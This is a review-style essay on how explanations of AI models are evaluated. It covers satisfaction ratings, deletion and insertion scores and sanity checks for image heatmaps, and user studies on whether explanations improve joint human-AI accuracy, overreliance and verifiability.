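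Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, made the stronger claim that most explanations, whatever their quality, raise satisfaction compared with none. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk to learn two chess tactics from an AI assistant. Participants tried up to ten practice puzzles, and the assistant recommended a move whenever they made a mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw an empty explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third group saw the recommendation with a useful explanation such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then attempted up to five test puzzles without help and rated nine statements on a seven-point scale.

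The ratings did not support the claim. Among the 96 people who answered, satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups, and if anything it looked highest without explanations. The team suggests that the explanations were annoying, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The result that did support their wider argument came from the test puzzles. The score for each puzzle was

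score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

so that solving one in two moves and 30 seconds earned 0.129. That was also the average with useful explanations. The average was 0.102 with empty ones, a significant difference, and 0.110 with none, which was not significantly different from either. A survey alone would have missed the advantage of useful explanations over empty ones.

The study excluded 44% of the test attempts because they were unfinished, very slow or full of errors. If the explanations affected who finished, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. Groups of about 30 are also too small to show that two kinds of explanation satisfy people equally, since a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

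The same team's second study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), addressed the problem of size with 189 participants, who learned to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security payments. In the test, their choices were off by an average of 2.5 years after useful explanations, 3.1 after empty ones and 2.9 after none. Satisfaction with the assistant differed by less than half a point on the seven-point scale between useful and empty explanations, though this result was only just statistically significant. Once again, people with empty explanations were no more satisfied with their practice than people with none.

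In the second study, people who said the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.39), but satisfaction with the assistant was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). Specific questions may be more informative than general ones. However, participants saw their errors and earnings during the test, before they answered the survey, so they may have been reporting their results instead of judging the explanations.

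Other experiments show that not every explanation pleases people. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, participants judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when it gave plausible but made-up explanations than when it gave none. People may not notice that a reasonable-sounding explanation is empty, but they can be put off by one they can compare with their own opinions.

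### Whether human evaluation rewards persuasion

Nauta and colleagues reported the objection that user studies favour simple explanations that agree with what participants already believe. Herman's short position paper *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) argued, without experiments, that this preference could gradually shape which methods the field produces. She calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful to the model as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some faithfulness to suit the reader, for example by being simpler or closer to what the reader expects.

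Herman uses the term "implicit human cognitive bias" for the influence of readers' expectations and mental habits. Publication makes this bias worse, because researchers publish the methods that score best and others copy them. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive or knowing which features of a method produced the high scores.

There is some evidence that people prefer simpler explanations. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), Lage and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with more complex ones. But simpler explanations may also help people more, so preferring them is harmful only when the simplification misleads.

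Herman proposed two remedies. One is to separate the two aims. A researcher would first build the most faithful explanation possible, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and check it with computed scores. Then the researcher would cut it to perhaps ten levels for human readers, and could see how much accuracy the cut had cost. The other remedy is to write the reader's expectations into the formula that the explanation method optimises, with a term such as

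C · Σ (y_user − y_expl)²

Here y_user is the output the reader expects from the model for a case, y_expl is the output the explanation implies, and C, between 0 and 1, is how confident the reader is in their own judgement. The term grows as the explanation departs from the reader's expectations. It still favours agreeable explanations, but this bias is explicit and a researcher can adjust it. Herman acknowledges that recording what readers know takes a lot of resources, and that any trait left out of the formula would still cause hidden bias.

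The argument is strongest against ratings. A test of whether people catch a model's mistakes rewards persuasion much less, because an explanation that makes a wrong answer convincing will lower the score. In the meal study, the ingredient lists scored better on trust but worse on helping people catch mistakes.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested persuasion more directly. They showed 125 people a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems that the participants were unlikely to solve themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 57% of them, and people who also saw an argument in its favour accepted 66%. The argument improved how accurately people told right answers from wrong ones only from 54% to 58%. When people saw arguments both for and against the answer, they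 accepted 57% and their accuracy was 60%.

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative. But the argument in favour raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 5, so it may have been somewhat informative. With 25 people in each group, the differences in accuracy could also be due to chance.

### Questions that ratings can answer

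Buçinca and colleagues wanted researchers to keep using ratings, but not as a substitute for measuring performance. Asking people is the natural way to answer questions about their opinions, such as whether they will use an explanation at all. An accurate explanation is useless if doctors close the window, and trust and preference may help predict whether they will read it and follow the advice. Hoffman and colleagues go further and suggest that persuading people to adopt a system may be the most direct test of it, though they note that many people would settle for shallow explanations.

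Ratings also help while a design is still changing. They can show that readers find an explanation too long, too sparse or irrelevant to their goals, and a designer can act on this without claiming that the explanation works. Asking people is the obvious way to learn how much effort an explanation seems to demand, which is central to the account of the meal experiments. Researchers also have to measure both confidence and performance to know whether confidence is justified. The trust ratings were needed to show that people put more trust in the version whose mistakes they were more likely to accept.

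The raters' expertise may matter too, since Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from experts in the subject. An experienced dietitian, for example, might notice that an ingredient list was useless. The researchers could not test this in their own studies, because they had chosen tasks that few participants knew well.

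## Whether computed scores for image heatmaps predict human understanding

Researchers mainly score heatmaps in three ways. They erase parts of the image and see how the model's output changes, compare the heatmap with a region that a person has marked, or scramble the model and check whether the heatmap changes. Several teams have separately tested whether people learn more about a model from heatmaps with better scores.

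### Erasing and restoring pixels

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two scores called deletion and insertion. To calculate a deletion score, a program ranks the pixels by their importance in the heatmap, blacks out the most important few, and runs the model on the damaged picture. It then removes the next few and continues until nothing is left. If the heatmap marks the pixels that the model relied on, the probability of the model's original answer falls quickly. The score is the area under the curve of this probability against the fraction of pixels removed. With n steps and recorded probabilities p₀, p₁, …, pₙ, it is

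deletion = (1/n) × [(p₀ + p₁)/2 + (p₁ + p₂)/2 + … + (pₙ₋₁ + pₙ)/2]

The score lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

As an invented example, suppose a picture of a dog has only four patches. The model's probability for "dog" is 0.05 when all four are blacked out. Visible ears add 0.45, the snout adds 0.30, the grass adds 0.10 and the sky adds nothing, so the whole picture gets 0.90. Heatmap A correctly ranks the patches by how much they add, and heatmap B puts the grass and sky first.

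| Patches removed | Heatmap A (ears, snout, grass, sky) | Heatmap B (grass, sky, snout, ears) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Deletion score | 0.28 | 0.64 |

For heatmap A, the calculation is (0.675 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.28. For insertion, the program starts with a heavily blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first. The score is again the area under the curve, but now higher is better. If blurred patches give the model as little information as black ones, heatmap A scores 0.67 and heatmap B scores 0.31.

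Both scores use only how the heatmap ranks the pixels. A heatmap that colours the ears bright red and everything else pale blue gets the same score as one with four nearly equal shades, if both rank the pixels the same way. A viewer would draw quite different conclusions from the two.

The scores also depend on how the program erases pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier can mistake an oval region restored on a plain background for a balloon. They used blurring for insertion because it avoids sharp edges, and it raised every method's score. They did not use it for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Half-erased pictures are also unlike the training data, and this alone may lower the probability. A variant called ROAR deals with this by retraining the classifier after each round of removal.

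These choices can favour one method over another. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) found in *Making Sense of Dependence* that sharper heatmaps did better on deletion and more spread-out ones did better on insertion. In their comparison, their own method did best on deletion, and RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues had introduced along with the scores, did best on insertion. RISE darkens random parts of a picture and records the effect on the output, much as the deletion score does. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that such scores favour methods that erase pixels in the same way as the scores do. Most studies erase every pixel, but some stop after as little as 3.6% of the picture, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023).

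### Comparing the heatmap with a human-drawn box

Another kind of score compares the heatmap with a box that a person has drawn around the object. In the pointing game, a heatmap counts as a hit if its brightest point lies inside the box, and a method's score is its share of hits. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the box and the brighter part of the heatmap by the total area the two cover. If the bright region covers 30 squares of a grid, the box covers 40 and they share 20, the score is 20 / (30 + 40 − 20) = 0.40. A pass-or-fail version, called weakly supervised localization, puts a box around the bright region and counts a success if the two boxes have an intersection over union above 0.5.

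A program computes box scores, but the standard is still a person's opinion about what matters in the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly from the road under it. A heatmap that correctly highlights the road gets a lower score. The opposite mistake, which *AttributionLab* (2023) calls confirmation bias, is to accept a heatmap because it covers the object when the network was using something else. Box scores therefore measure plausibility more than faithfulness, unless the researchers have independent evidence that the model relies on the object.

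### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights (the numbers it had learned) with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the heatmap at each stage. Randomizing the weights destroys what the model has learned, so a heatmap that barely changes cannot be explaining the model.

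The simplest heatmap in Adebayo and colleagues' study shows the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever they do. When the researchers scrambled the weights of image networks, the gradient heatmaps also changed. So did those from Grad-CAM, a popular method that combines gradients with the activity of the network's last convolutional layer to make a coarse heatmap. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same picture however much of the network they scrambled.

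Other methods, such as integrated gradients, were harder to classify. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one and multiplies the total by the real picture. The outline of a bird remained visible in its heatmaps after the researchers scrambled several blocks of the model's layers. But the positive and negative values no longer matched the original pattern, and a correlation that accounted for sign fell to zero almost immediately. A person comparing these heatmaps by eye could think the method had failed, even though it would pass if a program compared the signed values.

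Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. A network can reach over 95% accuracy on such data only by memorising it, so it learns nothing about what the objects look like. If a medical heatmap looked the same whether the network was trained on real or random diagnoses, it could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

A later reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), reports that the results depend on the pictures and the task. When networks were trained to classify only one of two objects in a picture, such as a digit and a shape, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed the test, as the plain gradient did. With a single object on an empty background, a trained network and a random one might both give a heatmap of that object, since there is little else to highlight. The logic of the test still holds,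 but failing it with one set of pictures does not show that a method always ignores the model.

### Why leave people out, and why include them

Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. To recognise that a heatmap matches the network's computation, a person would already have to know that computation, and so would not need the heatmap. Petsiuk and colleagues make a similar argument about images, and say that keeping people out of the evaluation makes it reflect more fairly how the classifier solves the problem.

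This argument is convincing for faithfulness, but a faithful explanation, such as a printout of every number in a network, can still teach people nothing. Colin and colleagues suggest that every heatmap is also limited because it shows which part of an image the model used but not which feature of that part mattered. If a heatmap highlights an animal's ear, the viewer still does not know whether the model responded to a pointed tip or a broad base.

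*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the claim that faithful explanations help people into two assumptions. The first is that the explanation accurately reflects the model, and the second is that this accuracy improves people's understanding. Researchers have written a great deal about the first but tested the second much less.

### Box scores and people's decisions

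Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, showed 320 lay participants a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and asked them to decide whether the label was right. Some saw only this information. Others also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence. Another group also saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label, and another saw a heatmap from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the network.

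Half of the participants judged ImageNet images of everyday objects and animals, and half judged breeds of dog. On ImageNet, accuracy was 72.4% with the confidence score alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with Extremal Perturbation and 76.1% with similar photographs. The heatmap that ignored the network gave 72.1%, about the same as Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, accuracy was between 57% and 62%, and no explanation improved on the confidence score alone. Two thirds of the labels in the test were wrong, because the team had included many mistakes and deliberately altered pictures. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any of the five groups scored on dogs.

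These averages come from an artificially hard mix of pictures. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the unaltered ImageNet photographs by how often each kind occurs in practice, people with heatmaps were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence level. About half of this gain came from the confidence score. On dog breeds, people with heatmaps were less accurate than the program.

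The team then checked whether people did better on correctly classified photographs when the heatmap matched the human-drawn box more closely. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for weakly supervised localization. All other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap barely overlapped the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

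These figures may understate the true relationship, because few people saw each picture. The 161 ImageNet participants gave 4,830 answers about 450 photographs, each in five versions, which is about two answers per version. If the share of people who would judge a photograph correctly averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between photographs, even a score that tracked this share perfectly would correlate at only about 0.5 with the answers of two people. The correlations also cover only correct labels, so they cannot show whether heatmaps with high box scores help people notice the network's mistakes.

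Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found a similar lack of agreement in *HIVE*, using different tasks. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, testing four explanation methods on photographs of birds and everyday objects. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. For Grad-CAM, the correlations between participants' confidence and three box scores were near zero.

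In the main task, participants saw explanations for four possible labels, with the label names hidden, and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants were right 71% of the time when the network was right but only 26% when it was wrong. Again, the box scores had no meaningful relationship with participants' choices. When the researchers told another group what was in each everyday photograph, accuracy was slightly lower. The researchers suggest that knowing the object may lead people to prefer heatmaps that outline it neatly, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

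Critics of the study have mostly objected to how it treated prototype explanations. Colin and colleagues think it was unfair to simplify the more complicated explanations before showing them to participants, since complexity is one of the things a test should measure. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the activation values these models use and asked people for finely graded ratings of vague qualities. Neither objection much affects the comparison between Grad-CAM and the box scores.

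### Deletion scores and what people learned

Colin and colleagues tested whether explanations taught people to predict the model's output. Participants in the study by Nguyen and colleagues could sometimes answer from the photograph alone, and those in the study by Kim and colleagues could see the explanations while they answered. Colin and colleagues' participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for seven new pictures without explanations. They did this three times. Different people used each method, so practice could not favour one over another. Of the 1,150 participants, about 240 in each of the three experiments passed the checks for attention and effort, or roughly 30 for each version.

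In one experiment, the network distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the snow or grass in the background. A second used two families of leaves that non-specialists find hard to tell apart, and a third used two species of fox that a network often confused. In each experiment, one group saw no explanations, and another saw a map of the most visually striking areas that did not depend on the model. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds, for these two groups and three of the six methods. SmoothGrad is a gradient heatmap averaged over noisy copies of the picture.

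| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

Grad-CAM helped most with huskies and wolves, where people only had to notice that the model was using the background. Gradient heatmaps helped little there but were among the best for leaves. None of the six methods helped with foxes.

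The heatmap unrelated to the model did not clearly help participants in any experiment. This fits the reasoning behind the scrambling test, because people cannot learn about a model from a heatmap that ignores it. Nguyen and colleagues did not find that such heatmaps helped people less, but their participants could judge whether a label was right without understanding the model. A test can show that faithful heatmaps are better than unfaithful ones only if the task requires participants to know something about the model.

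Deletion scores did not predict which methods would be useful. Some of the least useful methods for huskies and leaves had some of the best scores, and a lack of faithfulness did not explain the failure on foxes. Colin and colleagues saw signs of a negative relationship between the scores and usefulness, and warned that focusing on faithfulness may make explanations less useful.

The evidence for that warning is thin. Each experiment compared only six methods, and a correlation across six points must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The fox experiment could add little evidence because no method was useful in it. The study makes it unlikely that the best deletion score reliably identifies the most useful heatmap, but a moderate positive relationship remains possible. The heatmaps also differed in sharpness, clutter and level of detail, and any of these differences could hide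 a benefit of faithfulness.

Colin and colleagues looked for scores that would better predict how much heatmaps help people. They estimated each heatmap's complexity from the size of a compressed image file, and simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful for huskies and wolves but not for leaves. Similarity was a stronger predictor: heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, as estimated by a program designed to imitate human judgements of similarity. This supports the idea that heatmaps fail when people need to know what feature the model used and not just where it is. But the team tested this idea after seeing the results, on only three pairs of classes, and the pair of fox classes may differ from the other two in many ways.

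### Setting the correctness in advance

Baer and colleagues wanted explanations that looked alike and differed only in correctness, so they avoided comparing different methods. Creating such explanations requires knowing the correct one. No one knows that for an ordinary trained network, so they invented the data and simulated the AI's decisions.

Each of the 200 participants saw line graphs of 200 time points. Each graph had random ups and downs plus one feature 30 points long, which was a peak in Class A and a valley in Class B. The random part contained peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the important one was hard to find without help. A heatmap over the graph marked its position but did not reveal the class, so participants still had to look at the line beneath the highlighted region and work out how the classes differed.

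The researchers made some explanations less correct by sliding the highlighted region sideways. In the four groups, the region overlapped the true feature by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Every heatmap had the same kind of noise and smoothing, and participants had no way to tell which version they had. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions for 20 new graphs with heatmaps but no feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

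| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Correct predictions | Named the real pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and at 55% than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. It did not detectably drop between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop as large as 10 points. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers had preregistered all these comparisons.

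They interpret the pattern as a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which explanations stop being useful. A simpler description is that accuracy fell until it was close to guessing and could not fall much further. The estimated losses from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were about the same size, so a steady decline in that range would also fit the results.

The averages hide large differences between people. Even with fully correct heatmaps, fewer than half of the participants (23 of 51) predicted at least 80% of the decisions, and many of the rest did little better than guess. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured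 regions, and some of them may never have thought to look at the line underneath.

Some people who predicted well gave the wrong explanation. Of the 23 who scored at least 80% with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the correct pattern, the peaks and valleys. Nine described a different pattern, such as a trend or the position of the coloured region, and two said they had found no pattern or described only the heatmap. People who named the correct pattern usually predicted well, with 12 of the 14 scoring at least 80%. When the heatmaps were 85% correct, only eight of the 17 who named it scored that high.

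This makes forward simulation a less clear measure of understanding. A person may learn to associate certain shapes highlighted by the heatmap with each class without correctly understanding the AI's rule. They may also know the rule but find it hard to put into words, which is likely when the graphs are unfamiliar and they are asked only one open question. In either case, a good prediction score does not guarantee that the person could explain the AI's decisions or recognise when its rule was a bad one.

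Participants' ratings of their own understanding were less sensitive to heatmap correctness than their predictions were. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although predictions in that group were close to guessing. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy in the group with fully correct heatmaps and almost not at all in the others, so people with faulty explanations generally could not tell whether they had understood.

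The experiment shows that correctness can affect understanding, which the comparisons between existing methods had not shown. According to Baer and colleagues, Morrison and colleagues also found that deliberately wrong explanations made people worse at classifying birds, especially non-experts. Large differences in correctness therefore seem to affect understanding. Baer and colleagues also describe a study in which Kares and colleagues compared three existing heatmap methods and found that the best one depended on whether they used computed scores, tests of understanding or participants' ratings.

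However, the percentages do not carry over to other scores. Baer and colleagues measured overlap with the region that determined the AI's decision, whereas box scores measure overlap with what a person thinks is important. Baer and colleagues did not test deletion scores, and nobody knows what deletion score corresponds to 85% correctness. In the original comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues, the average deletion scores on one network were 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. There is no evidence on whether a reader would notice a difference of that size.

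The simulated AI was also always right, so a correct explanation of the AI was a correct explanation of the task as well. In practice, models sometimes rely on something irrelevant, and people may not learn as well from a heatmap that faithfully shows this. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether a heatmap with 55% overlap is useless or misleading.

### Claims that a computed score can support

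Computed scores are best suited to claims about the model. Researchers can use the scrambling test to reject heatmaps that don't depend on the model, if they choose pictures for which a trained and an untrained network should give different heatmaps, such as pictures with two objects. They can also use deletion and insertion to compare versions of a method while developing it, preferably with more than one way of erasing pixels, since a ranking that changes when pixels are blurred instead of blacked out is weak evidence. These results alone can support a claim that heatmaps track the model's output more closely, but not that they make the model easier to understand.

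Researchers can also reasonably use a score to remove badly wrong explanations before testing the rest with people. The evidence for this is strongest when researchers built the data themselves and know which features the model uses. The evidence is much weaker for choosing between two methods with similar scores, and a team that tests only the top scorer could easily discard the more useful one. Box scores are the weakest basis for either decision. *AttributionLab* still recommends comparing heatmaps with human expectations when debugging, where a heatmap far from the object is a reason to examine both the method and the model.

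User studies can be inexpensive, so cost is often a weak reason to rely on computed scores instead. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 participants, and Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method at about $50 per experiment. Designing the task and the screens takes far more effort than paying participants, but both teams have published their materials for others to reuse.

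## Whether explanations make people and AI more accurate together

Explanations can teach people how a model works, and they can also help people make better decisions with the model's advice. Testing whether they improve decisions requires measuring accuracy on comparable cases under four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's answer, and the person with both the answer and an explanation. The difference in accuracy between the last two is the benefit of the explanation. If the person and AI together are more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone, the result is called complementary performance.

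Suppose people answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, the AI answers 80% correctly, and people who see the AI's answers get 77% right. A study that only compares people with and without the AI can report a gain of seven points, even though the AI alone scores three points higher than people who see its answers.

Two rates help to show where the points went. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance is the share of its correct answers that they reject. If a is the AI's accuracy, o is overreliance and u is underreliance, then on yes-or-no questions

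accuracy together = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

The table applies this to 100 questions, of which the AI gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

| What people do | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct when AI is right | Correct when AI is wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0% | 100% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Use the AI without explanations | 10% | 75% | 72 | 5 | 77 |
| Accept more of everything after explanations | 5% | 85% | 76 | 3 | 79 |
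| Catch more mistakes after explanations | 5% | 50% | 76 | 10 | 86 |

In the third row, explanations raise accuracy by two points but make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would count this as a success. People and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone only when people correct more of its wrong answers than they change from right to wrong, as in the last row.

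How much the pair could gain depends on whether the person and the AI make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, a person who always knew whom to believe would score 94%, because at least one of them is right on that share of the questions (1 − 0.30 × 0.20, where 0.30 is the person's error rate and 0.20 is the AI's). If people fail on every question that the AI fails on, the limit is 80%, and an explanation of the AI's answers could raise it only if it also taught people something about the subject.

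Most of the experiments judge human-AI pairs by their accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, warns that using accuracy alone risks encouraging unfair decisions.

### An AI about as accurate as its users

In early experiments, explanations seemed to make people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight of these experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and concluded that the AI would have done better alone in every case. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them follow its advice more often improves their accuracy.

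Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 workers on Mechanical Turk for three tasks, which were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In pilot studies, unaided people were right about 87% of beer reviews, 85% of book reviews and 67% of LSAT questions. The team picked 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which the AI was 84% accurate, and 20 LSAT questions on which it was 65% accurate. People who labelled reviews earned a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not achieve by copying the AI.

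About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and others saw these and an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or by a member of the team. For the LSAT, it was a short argument that the team wrote or adapted from a preparation book.

On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were 89% accurate. This is called complementary performance, because people and AI together did better than either alone. When highlights explaining the AI's chosen answer were added, accuracy was 88%. On the other two tasks, too, every version achieved complementary performance, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

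This null result is more informative than many, at least for the beer reviews. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads puts the effect of the highlights between a loss of about 2.5 points and a gain of about half a point. But the comparison group already knew the AI's confidence. Explanations might have been more help to people who saw only its answer.

The small differences in overall accuracy also hid larger effects in opposite directions. On beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation for the AI's answer were more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The evidence about wrong answers comes from only eight beer reviews and seven LSAT questions, however many people answered them. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong.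 Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people had learned to distrust the AI because its mistakes were obvious.

The team also tested explanations that gave reasons for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Lowering the cost of checking

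In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) replied that people accept wrong answers when checking them is too much work. Reading an argument about an LSAT question can take as much effort as answering the question, and in the meal experiments, judging a list of ingredients is about as hard as judging the meal. People have little reason to use an explanation that saves them no effort. On this account, overreliance should fall when the task is hard but the explanation makes the answer easy to check.

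They tested this with 731 people in five studies. Participants saw a maze with four exits, only one of which they could reach from the start, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people in pilot tests. Four exits made overreliance easier to detect than a yes-or-no question would have, because someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong answer only a quarter of the time instead of half.

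The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first study, highlighted paths reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 squares by 50) but had no detectable effect on it in small mazes (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). The team had predicted a reduction in medium mazes too. In an exploratory analysis, the paths also raised accuracy in large mazes.

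The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". The information was the same, but participants had to trace the route themselves. In both medium and large mazes, overreliance was higher than with highlights and no different from overreliance with no explanation. In another version, the team coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, which made mistakes almost impossible to miss. Nobody accepted a wrong answer in that version, though only 15 people saw it.

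In the fourth study, participants overrelied on the AI less when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. Highlighted paths helped again. The fifth study measured how much money people thought an explanation was worth, and they valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow.

The experiments show that overreliance changes with effort and reward, which seriously challenges the idea that people inevitably accept whatever an AI explains to them. They are less conclusive about explanations in general. Each person in the large-maze condition of the first study saw only three wrong suggestions in the main test. More importantly, every wrong suggestion came with visible proof that it was wrong, which a feature attribution for a loan decision cannot provide. The account is also rather hard to disprove. The team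 suggests that the medium maze was not hard enough, but researchers could explain any null result this way unless they measure effort separately, as the fifth study began to do.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Two members of Bansal's team later proposed a more specific condition. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let a person check whether the AI's answer is correct. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. For example, finding a way through a large maze takes a long search, but following a marked path takes a few seconds.

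The same kind of explanation can let a reader check an AI's answer in one case but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can accept the answer immediately. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check whether the review ends by condemning the film. What the explanation must show also depends on the question. If the task were to find which of three exits is closest, the reader would need to see the shortest path to each exit, not just one highlighted path, to check the answer. Fok and Weld predicted this but did not test it.

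Feature attributions can sometimes expose a mistake, for example when a cancer classifier relies on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps in practice. A model can give a sensible-looking reason for a wrong answer, and a careful person may reject a correct answer because the model's reason for it is bad. Someone who correctly rejects the AI's reasoning still has to solve the problem from scratch. In tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can verify the answer when the decision is made.

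They supported the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier papers. In 21, the explanations did not allow verification and the pair did not achieve complementary performance. In three more, the pair achieved it without verification, but also achieved it when no explanations were given. In the remaining five, which included the maze experiments, the explanations allowed verification and the pair achieved complementary performance.

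The theory's perfect fit across 29 results should raise some suspicion. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and do not describe anyone classifying them without knowing the results. One of the five successes, Feng and Boyd-Graber's study of quiz questions, also appears to be one that Bansal and colleagues had listed among those where the AI would have done better alone. The theory would be easier to test if independent judges rated how well each explanation allows verification before anyone measured its effect on accuracy.

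An explanation's faithfulness to how the AI reached its answer may matter less for a single decision than most of the field assumes. For example, a highlighted path through a maze helps a person check the AI's solution even if the AI found the exit by some other method.

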